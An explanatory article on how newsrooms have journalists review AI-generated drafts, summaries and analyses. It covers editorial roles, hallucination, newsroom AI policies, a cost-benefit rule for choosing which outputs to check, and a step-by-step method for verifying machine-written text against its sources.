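# Human review of AI tools in newsrooms, and the knowledge gap between engineers and journalists

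## What newsroom AI tools do and what an editor's check is

Human review of AI tools in newsrooms means that a journalist checks what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces before the newsroom relies on it or publishes it. News organisations use AI systems to draft and rewrite stories, write summaries and headlines, and search documents and data. These systems make factual errors, often in fluent prose with no sign of a problem. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), Ramaa Sharma spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries and found that almost all the newsrooms saw human oversight as their primary safeguard.

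The arrangement depends on both engineers and journalists. Engineers (here including data scientists) build and maintain the tools and know how they generate text. Journalists check the text and know what a publishable story requires. Much of the difficulty with human review comes from how little each group knows about the other's work.

### From reporter to publication

The review of AI output borrows its roles from the system newsrooms used to check stories long before they had AI. Under the policies The Washington Post had online in February 2020, reporters have the primary responsibility for fact-checking their own stories. For a story about a city's new budget, the reporter would compare the figures with the budget document and the quotations with notes or a recording. An assignment editor, who runs a desk such as local news and has often discussed the story with the reporter from the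 start, then gives it a first review. The Daily Herald's *A story's route from reporter's notes to your eyes* describes this review at a smaller paper, where the editor checks the story for clarity, balance, completeness, accuracy, word use and grammar.

The story then goes to the copy desk, where copy editors, or sub-editors in Britain, confirm names, dates, locations and quotations, according to Media Helping Media's *The roles of reporters and sub-editors*. Senior editors oversee the day's whole output. Few stories go through every stage, though. At the Post, breaking news often goes to a copy editor for its first review, and the number of editors who read a story depends on its complexity, its sensitivity and the time available. At the Daily Herald, a second editor looks at the story and posts it online, and the process often starts again when the reporter adds something.

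Large newsrooms also have a standards editor, who is responsible for the rules on accuracy, sourcing and corrections. The budget story would probably reach this person only if it rested on something like an anonymous accusation against the mayor. Laura Wides-Muñoz, a standards director at NBC News, says in NBCU Academy's *Journalistic Standards Have Never Been More Vital* that the standards team are not fact-checkers, although they spot-check some information. They advise on fairness, attribution and transparency, and consider whether a decision fits past coverage and how it will affect later stories. Poynter (2019) said a standards editor might be a luxury for the largest organisations, so in many newsrooms an ordinary editor presumably handles these questions.

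The Post's policy states only that the editors' review "may include fact-checking". This works when a reporter wrote the draft, because the reporter can tell the editors where a figure came from. When a machine wrote it, no one can do that until a journalist reads the source material and takes on the reporter's role.

An editor's check is also a decision. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, divides editorial authority into three parts: the right to decide what to publish, recognised standing to judge what is true, and responsibility for the result. A newsroom can build the right to decide into its workflow as a review step, a set point where a named person or a program checks an output and can stop it. A spelling checker that blocks publication is a review step, but it has neither recognised standing to judge what is true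 nor responsibility for the result.

### The tools and their vocabulary

Most current newsroom AI tools run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text. The model writes by calculating which words could plausibly follow the text so far, adding one of them, and repeating the process. The prompt is the instructions and material the model starts from. If a reporter pastes in a 60-page document and asks for a 300-word summary, the request and the document together form the prompt.

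Including the document in the prompt makes faithful sentences more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because the prediction procedure has no separate step for checking finished sentences against the source. If the document gives a tax rise of 3% and the summary gives 4%, the summary contains a hallucination, which is content that an LLM states as fact but that its source material does not support. An invented quotation is also a hallucination. So is a true statement about the mayor that does not appear in the document, because a reviewer who has only the document cannot confirm it.

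A tool built for a newsroom usually combines the model with other software. One program may fetch relevant documents, another may assemble the prompt, and a third may check the length of the result before an editor sees it. The pipeline is the full series of steps from source material to published text, including human edits. Errors can enter at any step, which makes their causes hard to find.

Newsroom AI tools fall into three broad groups by the work they do. In the Cronkite School's *A Field Report*, Djordje Padejski catalogued 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025, and found that routine production work dominates.

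- **Drafting and rewriting.** An LLM turns notes, a press release or an agency report into a draft, or adapts a finished story to another length, language or format.
- **Summaries and headlines.** The source is normally the newsroom's own finished story. Readers see much of this work directly: Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that an average of 20% of survey respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.
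- **Document and data analysis.** The tool sorts or searches material too large for reporters to read, such as recordings of public meetings. The Philadelphia Inquirer, for instance, developed a tool called Scribe that transcribes videos of such meetings. The output is a lead for a reporter and may never appear in print.

Padejski also found that AI summaries, chatbots and other products for readers had proved far more vulnerable to errors and reputational damage than tools used only inside the newsroom. A reporter can catch an error in an internal transcript before it reaches the public, but only if they check the transcript against the recording.

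### How widely newsrooms use AI

A large majority of individual journalists use AI tools. Muck Rack (2026) found that 82% of 897 journalists, most of them in the United States, used at least one, up from 77% a year earlier. In a Cision survey, 21% used none, down from 33% (Abramo, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*, 2026). The most common uses in that survey were brainstorming story angles and interview questions (48%), research and fact-checking (43%) and transcription or summarising (41%). Both companies sell software to public relations firms, and Cision recruited its 1,899 respondents in 19 markets through its own networks (Radio Ink, *Cuts Nearly Match Misinformation as Journalists' Top Challenge*, 2026). Neither sample was random, although the two results are close.

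Figures for whole newsrooms look lower. *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April 2026 for the consultancy FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. About 78% used AI in some way for transcription and translation, but the share was typically between 21% and 40% for other kinds of work. Fully autonomous use was 10% for transcription and at most 4% for anything else.

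The difference is probably due partly to the questions asked. Muck Rack counted journalists who use ChatGPT now and then, whereas Lambertini and colleagues asked newsroom leaders how far AI was part of daily production. If so, journalists do a fair amount of their AI work on their own initiative, outside any pipeline the newsroom set up and any review step attached to it.

A widely repeated figure from the same survey is that 57% of newsrooms have no AI representation. The Reuters Institute article says they have none "in their organisations", which is too strong. Of the 365 respondents who answered the question, 34% had no dedicated AI lead, and another 23% had one among executives outside the newsroom. So the 57% lack anyone *in the newsroom* with authority over AI. Only 22% had AI staff embedded in the editorial team. Those newsrooms reported the highest levels of AI knowledge and use,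 but the survey cannot show whether the embedded staff produced the knowledge or whether newsrooms already keen on AI hired them.

A third way to measure adoption is to examine what newspapers publish. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran about 186,000 online articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, which usually have fewer editors to check articles. Pangram's maker co-wrote the study, which is a reason for some caution, but outside researchers cited in the study put the detector's false-positive rate at 0.08%, far too low to account for the result. A rival detector agreed with Pangram on 88% of a test set, and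 most disagreements were over articles that Pangram had flagged as AI.

### Templates and language models

Automated news is older than LLMs. *Automated Journalism in UK Local Newsrooms* (Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of system. In one, a journalist writes a text template and software inserts data by fixed rules. In the other, a trained model composes the text. The first kind, template automation, is older, and its defining property is that the same data always gives the same text.

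The British news agency RADAR (Reporters and Data and Robots) produced about 8,000 local stories a month with five data reporters and two editors, according to CJR's *Boosting local news with data journalism and automation* (2019). A reporter took a government dataset with figures for each area, found the newsworthy angles, and wrote one template that yielded about 200 local versions. In a story on road accidents, readers in Shropshire learned that 18 people had died on the county's roads in 2017, and readers elsewhere saw their own county's number at the same point in the text.

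Templates also contain if-then rules that choose the wording. Nicholas Diakopoulos, in Nieman Lab's *Droidward and Botstein can’t do it all* (2019), gives the example of an earthquake report that uses "strong earthquake" if the magnitude is above 7 and "minor earthquake" if it is below 4. A quake of magnitude 5 meets neither condition, so the software has nothing to write unless there is another rule.

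RADAR checked its work in three stages, which Diakopoulos compares to software engineers debugging a script. One journalist read a sample of the finished stories. Another traced the claims in a story back to the original data. Then an editor checked the template's logic for errors and omissions. Reading a sample helps catch clumsy or absurd sentences, and tracing claims catches a figure taken from the wrong column, but both can miss a rare fault. If a faulty rule affects 5 of 200 stories, a journalist who reads 10 at random has about a 77% chance of seeing none of the five. An editor who reads the rule can find the fault and repair all five stories with one correction.

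This is why a few people could take responsibility for 8,000 stories a month. If the template and the data are right, every story is right, including those that nobody read. The data remain the weak point, since an error in the government's figures would pass all three stages. Subscribing newspapers may also do little further checking of the text. JPI Media, a newspaper chain that subscribed to the service, published 95% of RADAR's stories with only minor changes and a local headline.

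Checking an LLM's instructions is not enough to verify its output. An editor can find nothing wrong with a prompt, and the model may still misstate a number in one summary out of fifty. Most tools also choose among likely words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct text one time and a faulty one the next. Suppose an LLM writes 200 summaries and 4 contain a false statement. An editor who reads ten at random will miss all four about 81% of the time, much as with the template. But when a reviewer does find one of the LLM's errors, there may be no shared rule to repair, and the other three summaries stay wrong until somebody reads them.

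Russell and colleagues found some evidence that this happens in print. Of the articles their detector labelled AI-generated, 41% contained hallucinated claims, 8.2 times the rate in articles labelled human-written. Any review these articles received before publication had not removed the errors, but the researchers could not tell whether anyone had reviewed them.

RADAR still works from templates. News Machines, a newsletter whose writer visited the agency, reports that RADAR did 630 projects in a year and produced up to 300 stories from a single dataset. PA Media, which part-owns RADAR, is developing LLM summaries for radio and requires a person to approve all the AI-generated content in them.

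### What "human in the loop" can mean

Such a requirement is usually called "human in the loop". People in computing use the phrase loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to any approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. In newsroom rules, it generally has a narrower meaning, which is that a person must approve or correct an AI output before anyone uses or publishes it. In practice, people in the industry use the phrase for at least three different activities.

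In the strict version of an editor's check, a person approves each output. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of four Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 election, found that all four had guidelines requiring a human to approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exceptions clearly marked. At the Associated Press, software suggested tags for thousands of news photos a day, and in 2019 editors were still approving the tags on every image. Only this version has a person review every output before the public sees it. It is also the most expensive, and it relies on close attention, though people tend to check less carefully when a machine did the work (automation bias). Even an attentive reviewer works mainly from what is on the page. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) found that journalists checked what the AI returned but not necessarily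 what it had left out.

Sampling means that a person reads some outputs and the rest are used unread. This was sound for RADAR's templates because an editor had also inspected the logic that every story shared. With an LLM, a sample gives an estimate of how often the tool fails. That estimate helps in deciding whether to keep the tool, but it does not show that any particular unread text is free of errors.

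Reviewing many outputs together can reveal faults that can't be seen in a single text. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gives the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns more often than female ones, which a reviewer could detect across 10,000 texts but not from one. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, expects this kind of oversight to become more necessary as AI takes a larger part in news production, and treats it as an addition to checking individual cases. Individual checks are still needed because a pattern becomes visible only after the tool has produced many texts, and the newsroom may have published most of them by then.

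## Deciding which outputs a person must check

Editors don't have time to check everything AI tools produce with equal care, so a newsroom that relies on human review has to decide where to put the review steps. A headline for a match report and a summary of a murder trial may come from the same model, but they need different checks.

### What makes a check worthwhile

The most obvious consideration is the harm an error could do. A garbled plot in a summary of a film review harms few people, but a wrong verdict in a summary of a trial can wreck someone's reputation and expose the newsroom to a defamation claim. The subject of the story is only a rough guide to that harm, because a sports headline can also falsely accuse a player of doping.

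Some errors are easier to undo than others. An editor can correct a web page in minutes but can't take back a push alert or a printed page. How soon someone notices an error also matters. In *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*, a comparison of Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian, Bucy (2026) points out that traders quickly spot a wrong figure in market news, while an error in political or investigative reporting may stay hidden for months or years. Quick discovery limits the damage but doesn't prevent all of it, because some traders will already have acted on the figure.

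How long a check takes depends largely on whether the checker has the source at hand. A tool that suggests headlines works from a finished story, so the editor can check the headline against it. An answer from a research chatbot may come with no source. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, tells its staff to treat AI-generated material as unverified source material and to confirm the facts independently, so its journalists must find a source even if the tool gives none.

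The checker also needs to know the material. According to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*, the Minnesota Star Tribune used ChatGPT to translate a diary that the attacker in a shooting had written in imitation Cyrillic, then had language experts check the result. An editor who couldn't read the original could have judged only whether the English made sense. Associated Press' *Updates to generative AI standards*, an earlier version of the agency's rules, assigned AI translations into Spanish to its Spanish-language translation staff. Even a fluent translation can mislead, and CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, warns that non-experts may not notice when a tool assumes that doctors are men and nurses are women.

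The volume of output limits how much editors can check. News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* reports that the Associated Press (AP) generates about 2,000 articles and 3,000 photos a day, compared with about 200 articles at the New York Times. If AP attached an AI summary to every article and an editor spent three minutes checking each one, the checks would take 100 hours a day, or more than twelve eight-hour shifts.

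Whether readers will see an output is an imperfect guide to whether a person must check it. The BBC's *Guidance* on AI allows high-level oversight of a recommendation engine, which chooses what audiences are offered. It requires a person to engage with the detailed output when journalists use AI to analyse data for a project, although the audience may never see that output. This difference makes sense because a figure from the analysis can become the central claim of a story.

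### A rule for comparing costs

These considerations often conflict, and a simple inequality helps to combine them. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains a serious error, and d is the chance that the checker catches and corrects the error if there is one. L is the loss if the newsroom publishes the error or relies on it, and c is the cost of the check. Without a check, the newsroom's expected loss is p × L. With a check, the newsroom pays c, and its expected loss from errors that remain is p × (1 − d) × L. The check therefore reduces the expected loss from errors by p × d × L and costs c.

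Harm and reversibility affect L. A checker who has the source and knows the subject will have a higher d and probably a lower c. The numbers below are invented, including the £45 an hour for a reviewer's time.

| Output | p | d | L | p × d × L | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports headline | 0.5% | 95% | £200 | £0.95 | £0.50 (40 seconds) |
| Court summary | 2% | 70% | £50,000 | £700 | £15 (20 minutes) |
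| One internal search result | 10% | 90% | £2 | £0.18 | £1.50 (2 minutes) |

The headline is only just worth checking. An error there does little harm, but the editor can compare the headline with the story in 40 seconds.

Checking court summaries saves many times what it costs, but it still leaves an expected loss of £300 per summary, because the checker misses 30% of serious errors. A second checker who caught half of the remaining errors would cost £15 and save another £150. The rule also compares checking only with not checking, and leaves out the option of not using the tool. If the tool saves £15 worth of a reporter's time per summary, the newsroom would do better to have reporters write court summaries, unless their edited versions contained serious errors nearly as often as the tool's checked summaries.

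For the search result, a separate check costs more than it saves, because an irrelevant document wastes only a couple of minutes of the reporter's time. But if the reporter wants to publish a fact from that document, and an error would cost £5,000, the same check is worth £450. The review step therefore belongs where a finding enters a story.

Reviewers' time is also limited, so c should include the value of whatever check the reviewer could have done instead. In one hour, an editor can check three court summaries and prevent £2,100 of expected losses, or check 90 headlines and prevent about £86. Both kinds of check are worth doing under the rule, but an editor with only one free hour should spend it on the court summaries.

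The weakest part of the rule is its dependence on L. A newsroom can roughly estimate legal fees and the cost of a correction, but it has no good way to put a monetary value on lost trust. It also has to decide whose losses to count. If a summary wrongly calls a man a convicted thief, he bears most of the harm. A newsroom that counts only its own losses will set L too low and check too few outputs.

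Newsrooms also rarely measure d. To measure it, an editor would have to plant known errors in drafts, or ask a second person to re-examine approved texts, and count what the first checker missed. With the numbers above, the headline check costs more than it saves if d is below 50%. The court check is still worthwhile at a d of only 10%, because it costs £15 and saves £100, but the remaining expected loss is then £900 instead of £300. A newsroom that hasn't measured d can therefore be confident that a court summary needs a check, but can't know whether the summary is safe to publish afterwards.

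Estimating p is easier because a newsroom can score a sample of outputs, but the result applies only to the task sampled. Bucy cites an October 2025 finding by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union that AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. That figure is of little use in estimating p for a tool that shortens a story the newsroom has already edited.

The formula also omits false alarms, which matter most when the checker is a program. Axios's AI tool, Axiomizer, suggests edits to reporters' copy, and staff keep testing whether it could also check facts. Eileen O'Reilly, Axios's head of standards and AI practices, says in CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that it misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong. Editors lose time on each false alarm, and if they act on one, they introduce an error.

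### What the written rules require

Newsroom policies list permitted and forbidden uses of AI rather than relying on formulas like this one. Most require some form of human oversight for any use they permit.

The table compares five organisations. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) summarises AP's July 2026 revision, and White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) lists an AP announcement of updated standards in October. The Guardian's rules are in Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026), which it amended in March. Futurism's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning About AI Use* quotes the New York Times' rules for freelancers; staff have separate guidelines. ProPublica is the smaller newsroom.

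| Organisation | Forbids | Allows with review | Allows without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, as summarised by MediaPost | Using AI in place of original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement | Early research, translation, transcription, document and story summaries, headlines, and help with grammar, spelling and search optimisation | Nothing |
| Guardian News & Media | Using AI to replace journalists' expertise | Careful use under active human oversight; significant use also needs a senior editor's approval and a notice to readers | Nothing |
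| BBC | Editorial use of AI without an accountable senior editorial figure | Creating, presenting and distributing content, with oversight suited to the use | Apparently single recommendations, since oversight of the engine may be high-level |
| New York Times, as quoted by Futurism | For freelancers: submitting anything that AI has generated, modified or enhanced, or that they have entered into an AI tool | For staff: approved tools, under separate guidelines | For freelancers: high-level brainstorming |
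| ProPublica | Misleading AI images, audio or video; confidential source documents in public AI tools | Any AI used in its work, such as transcription or document analysis | Nothing |

The rules in the "with review" column differ in what must be reviewed. AP requires a journalist to review every output. The Guardian also requires a senior duty editor, such as the managing editor, to approve any significant use of generative AI in a piece. That editor could approve the use of a tool to analyse parliamentary documents without checking any of its findings against the documents. The code's section on generative AI doesn't define "significant", so journalists have to judge when to ask for approval.

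The Guardian has also loosened its policy. As Bucy recounts, it used to bar AI-generated text and images intended for direct publication except in specific, exceptional circumstances. It now permits uses such as suggesting alt text, the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud.

The BBC makes much of this decision before anyone uses the tool. Under *Section 3*, its editorial guidelines on accuracy, the accountable senior figure should seek advice from the Editorial Policy unit before deciding to deploy an AI system, and that unit may consult an AI Risk Advisory Group. The BBC also prohibits any use of AI that would knowingly and materially mislead audiences, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

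The New York Times has the strictest ban on AI, but only for freelancers, who may not use it even to clean up or rephrase their own sentences, probably because the paper can't see how they produced a text. A ban still depends on someone detecting violations. In April 2026 the Times cut ties with a freelancer who admitted using AI on a book review, but it had already published the review, which contained plagiarised passages. Staff have made mistakes with AI too. In one article, the paper's Canada bureau chief presented an AI tool's summary of the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Weeks later, the Times said in a correction that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

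AP's list of permitted uses includes summarizing stories but not writing them. AP staff disagree about this limit. *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (Tani, 2026) reports that Aimee Rinehart, AP's senior product manager for AI, suggested in internal messages that reporters could gather quotes and let a model write the article. Some reporters objected angrily, and AP said the exchange didn't reflect its overall position.

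None of the five policies openly exempts published text from human review, but Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* does so for content such as chatbot responses. In place of that review, it requires clear safeguards, verified training material and regular monitoring by the editorial team.

CNTI reviewed three peer-reviewed papers that together covered 97 newsroom AI policies. It found that the policies focused more on AI outputs than on the systems behind them, and rarely gave practical guidance on tools from outside companies. An editor working under such a policy may know that a translation needs review but not what kinds of error the translation tool tends to make.

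### Who makes the decision

In the Reuters Institute article, Sharma describes three ways newsrooms govern their use of AI. They differ mainly in who decides where the review steps go.

In some newsrooms, journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without a policy or formal oversight, often because the organisation lacks the time or money to set these up. Each journalist then decides what to check, and editors may not know that a tool was used. But writing a policy needn't take much time or money. The Narwhal (2026), a Canadian online magazine, took some of the wording of its guidelines from Poynter's template.

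Other newsrooms start from written principles, add a committee drawn from several departments, and have people review AI-generated content. At Reuters, the editor-in-chief chairs the committee. Jane Barrett, the agency's head of product, told CJR that it meets monthly, tests tools against the agency's standards before approving them, and can shut a tool down if something goes wrong. The Wall Street Journal's task force includes enthusiasts and sceptics and aims to review its guidelines every six months.

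A committee still depends on busy editors to apply its principles. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible AI lead at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, told Sharma that middle managers were already busy with daily stories when she asked them to take on AI governance. Tav Klitgaard, chief executive of the Danish publisher Zetland, prefers principles to detailed rules because rules go out of date, but doubts that anyone reads Zetland's policy. Klitgaard relies on the staff's shared editorial ethics, which is easier in a small company than in an international agency.

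A few larger organisations, including YLE, the BBC and Czech Television, have dedicated responsible AI leads and teams. Czech Television's first responsible AI lead, Veronika Macurova Krizova, is an intellectual property lawyer who took up the post in January 2026. At the BBC, James Fletcher's team covers governance and risk, principles and policy, and evaluation and data science, while the Editorial Policy unit keeps control of the editorial principles. Fletcher wants people to make AI decisions the way they make other editorial decisions at the BBC, where thousands of staff decide on their own and consult a central team when they need help.

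A team with data scientists could measure how often a tool fails and how many errors reviewers catch. A committee that meets once a month would struggle to do this. Sharma's interviews don't show whether newsrooms with such teams publish fewer errors.

### Every output, or the risky ones

Newsrooms disagree about whether a person should check every output or only those that carry enough risk. AP's rule is the clearest example of checking every output. The BBC's is closer to the risk-based approach, because it requires oversight of every use but varies how thorough that oversight is.

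One argument for checking every output is that, as Guardian News & Media warns, generative AI tends to introduce errors "in unpredictable ways". If so, an editor can't reliably tell which outputs are safe before reading them, and even a harmless-looking match report may contain an invented doping ban. A rule without exceptions is also easy to remember and enforce. Under a risk-based rule, an editor on deadline has a reason to decide that a text is low-risk, and that decision might go unquestioned until the text turns out to be wrong.

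The strict rule is hard to apply at speed. Bucy reports that Reuters requires journalists to verify AI-generated claims before publication, yet can publish some financial alerts within six to eight seconds. In that time a journalist might check one highlighted figure against a company's press release, but couldn't read the release. Bucy's comparison draws on public documents, so it can't show what the journalists actually check. Still, the example suggests that a newsroom can keep its promise to review every output while checking very little of each one.

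Supporters of checking by risk argue that reviewers have limited time and attention. An editor who spends time on a safe headline has less left for the court summary, and tired reviewers catch less. Scroll, an Indian news site, has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff must review, according to Sharma. If a universal rule lowers d for every text, it can let through more serious errors than a selective rule would.

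People also can't check every output of some AI products. Martin Schori, former director of AI and innovation at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told CJR that the paper's chatbot has answered seven or eight million questions. At one minute per answer, checking seven million would take one person more than 60 years of full-time work, and readers expect an immediate reply. Schori also said the paper hasn't received any emails about the chatbot, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because readers usually can't tell when an answer is wrong. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, tests its chatbot for migrants every two weeks and has negotiated regular automated testing with the supplier. These tests don't help a reader who has already acted on a wrong answer. Politico has also released AI products whose output no editor reviewed.

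The two sides disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Both would check a court summary, and neither can check seven million chatbot answers in advance. They disagree about the many routine published texts in between, such as headlines and short summaries. A newsroom that produces 20 AI summaries a day can check them all, and has little reason to risk sorting them wrongly. One that produces 2,000 needs a way to rank them, and it needs measurements of p and d to know whether its ranking works.

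### Work arranged around the machine

In *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, Agnes Stenbom Swedling rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that a person's main job in an AI workflow is to judge what the machine produces. Stenbom Swedling, who founded the foresight lab IN/LAB at the media group Schibsted, argues that newsrooms are arranging work around what machines do well, such as speed, scale and finding patterns, and then fitting journalists in around the systems. She says this arrangement becomes increasingly hard to reverse once it is part of a newsroom's infrastructure.

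Stenbom Swedling's example is coverage of corporate earnings. In one version, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) collect company filings, write articles and distribute them immediately. Journalists are there mainly to take the blame for any errors, even though those errors are beyond their control. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from Madeleine Clare Elish, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

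In the other version, agents still write basic reports, but they also flag unusual patterns and suggest links to wider economic or political developments. Reporters interpret the results, decide which companies deserve investigation, and interview people. Stenbom Swedling calls the first arrangement machine-centric and the second human-centric. She thinks many publishers believe they are working towards the human-centric version but are building the machine-centric one, step by step and often unintentionally.

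Her essay supports this claim with argument and a hypothetical example, but gives no data on how many newsrooms work either way. The JP/Politikens group in Denmark has tried to reverse the order of decisions. Kasper Lindskow, its head of AI, told Sharma that the group starts developing a tool by defining the publisher's role in society, independently of the technology.

In the human-centric version, agents still write the basic reports, so someone has to decide whether a person reads each one before publication. The checks might be better, though, because a reporter who has studied a company's results and spoken to its finance director is more likely to notice a wrong profit figure than an editor who sees only the finished article.

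## Checking a machine-written draft or summary

An LLM's errors read as smoothly as the rest of its text, so a careful reviewer starts with the source material and checks each claim in the draft against it. By 2024, NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, had told its journalists to review AI summaries "line by line" and warned them that the tool was not a fact-checker, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Norway's public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*.

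### The check, step by step

The checker first finds the material the tool was supposed to work from and makes sure the tool received it. Nobody did this at the Danish newspaper Berlingske when a journalist used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). The tool never received the article and made up the results. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist.

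The checker also needs the original document, because an AI summary of it may contain errors. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of Mediahuis Ireland, summarised reports with AI tools and wrote blog posts from the summaries. A journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts.

The next step is to split the draft into separate claims. Suppose a tool writes a story from the minutes of a council committee. In the minutes, the finance director, Ana Ruiz, presents a 3% tax rise as one way to close a £2.4 million budget gap, and adds that nobody has costed the alternatives. Councillor Patel opposes any rise. The committee votes 5–4 to ask for a full report by March. The draft reads:

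> The council will raise taxes by 3% to close a £2.4 million budget gap, finance director Ana Ruiz said. "Families can't afford this," said Councillor Patel, but the committee backed the plan 5–4.

These two sentences contain at least six claims, and the checker looks for each one in the minutes.

| Claim in the draft | What is in the minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The budget gap is £2.4 million | The same figure | Supported |
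| Ana Ruiz is the finance director | The same name and title | Supported |
| The council will raise taxes by 3% | A 3% rise is one option | Contradicted |
| Ruiz said the council would do this | Ruiz only presented the option | Contradicted |
| Patel said "Families can't afford this" | Patel opposed a rise; no quotation | Not in the source |
| The committee backed the plan 5–4 | It voted 5–4 to ask for a report | Contradicted |

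Every name and number in the draft is correct, so an editor who checked only those would approve a false story. Unlike the contradicted claims, the quotation may be real. A recording of the meeting could confirm that Patel said it, but the editor has to leave it out until someone finds it there.

Quotations are worth checking word for word against the source because LLMs often get them wrong. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a newsroom which found that AI was most likely to garble quotes. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026), written with a colleague at Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in the Norwegian town of Røros, Vold recalls asking a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting. Several times the summary included quotations, although the minutes contained none. The content of the quotations wasn't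 exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words.

Fjell-Ljom reduced the problem by having the model also check the quotations in its own answer. An ordinary text search could do part of this job more predictably, by flagging any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the source. It would also flag quotations that the writer has legitimately shortened, and it would need a transcript if the source is a recording. Vold prefers fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules can do the work.

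An invented quotation can also misrepresent a person's position. The New York Times falsely quoted Poilievre as demanding that politicians who switch parties resign at once and run in a by-election. In the speech that the Times quoted in its correction, he wanted constituents to be able to petition to remove them.

The checker has to confirm that each name, number and date is correct and refers to the right thing. Fjell-Ljom's models mixed up dates and sums, and a correct sum attached to the wrong year is still an error. Statements and experiences also have to be attributed to the right person. McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, has a tool that rewrites staff stories for different audiences. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), the Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell, and one sentence conflated the experiences of different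 women. McClatchy described the problem more mildly, saying an editor had thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. A checker can miss either problem by confirming only that each detail appears somewhere in the notes, without checking whose account it belongs to.

These checks don't show what the draft leaves out. To find omissions, the checker has to list the main points of the source and look for each one in the draft. It helps to make the list before reading the draft, because a fluent summary can influence the checker's view of what mattered. In the council example, the list would include the uncosted alternatives and the March report, neither of which the draft mentions.

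Longer summaries seem to most need a check for missing facts. For CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), Hilke Schellmann and colleagues had four chatbots summarise local government meetings, ran each prompt five times, and compared the results with summaries written by people. The AI summaries of about 200 words contained almost no hallucinations, and those from three of the four tools outperformed the human versions. At about 500 words, the AI summaries had only about half the facts in the human ones. Newer models may do better, but a check for false statements alone would have missed these omissions.

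The checker then compares the tone and certainty of the draft with those of the source. Conclusions from Fjell-Ljom's models were worded with more certainty than their sources supported. The change can be as small as "may" becoming "will", "said" becoming "admitted", or a man accused of theft being called a thief. A claim-by-claim check catches these changes only if the checker treats the verb as part of the claim.

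Finally, someone has to read the whole text as it will appear, including anything added after the main check. In July 2026 Bristol Live published a Facebook post that ended with what appeared to be a chatbot message offering alternative headlines. Tobitt lists this among several such cases.

### Who can check a summary quickly

All these steps can take a minute or a whole morning, depending largely on how much of the source the checker already knows, as the experience of Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional daily owned by Schibsted Media, suggests. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. AI is not allowed to write those stories, but it summarizes each finished one. The reporter checks the summary, and then an editor does.

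Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports how long this takes according to the paper's development editor:

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter checks the AI version | A few seconds to two minutes |
| Editor checks it too | One to two minutes more |
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | Three to five minutes |

These are one editor's estimates, and nobody timed the work. Trattner also has a stake in the subject. Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre Trattner directs, and Trattner is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom. Trattner discloses these ties in the article.

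If the estimates are roughly right, the newsroom saves a small amount of time. If a reporter spends one minute checking a summary instead of four minutes writing it, the newsroom saves 45 to 60 minutes a day over 15 to 20 stories. At the slow end of the range, the reporter and editor together spend four minutes on a summary that the reporter could have written in three to five. In that case, the AI version saves staff time only if the editor would also have looked at a handwritten summary.

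The development editor also guessed that about one short version in ten needs a fix, which would be about two a day. Usually the grammar is clumsy or the summary leaves out what the reporter considers the main point. The editor said hallucinations almost never occur, and the paper knows of no critical mistake it has published in one of these summaries. But these figures include only the faults that somebody noticed.

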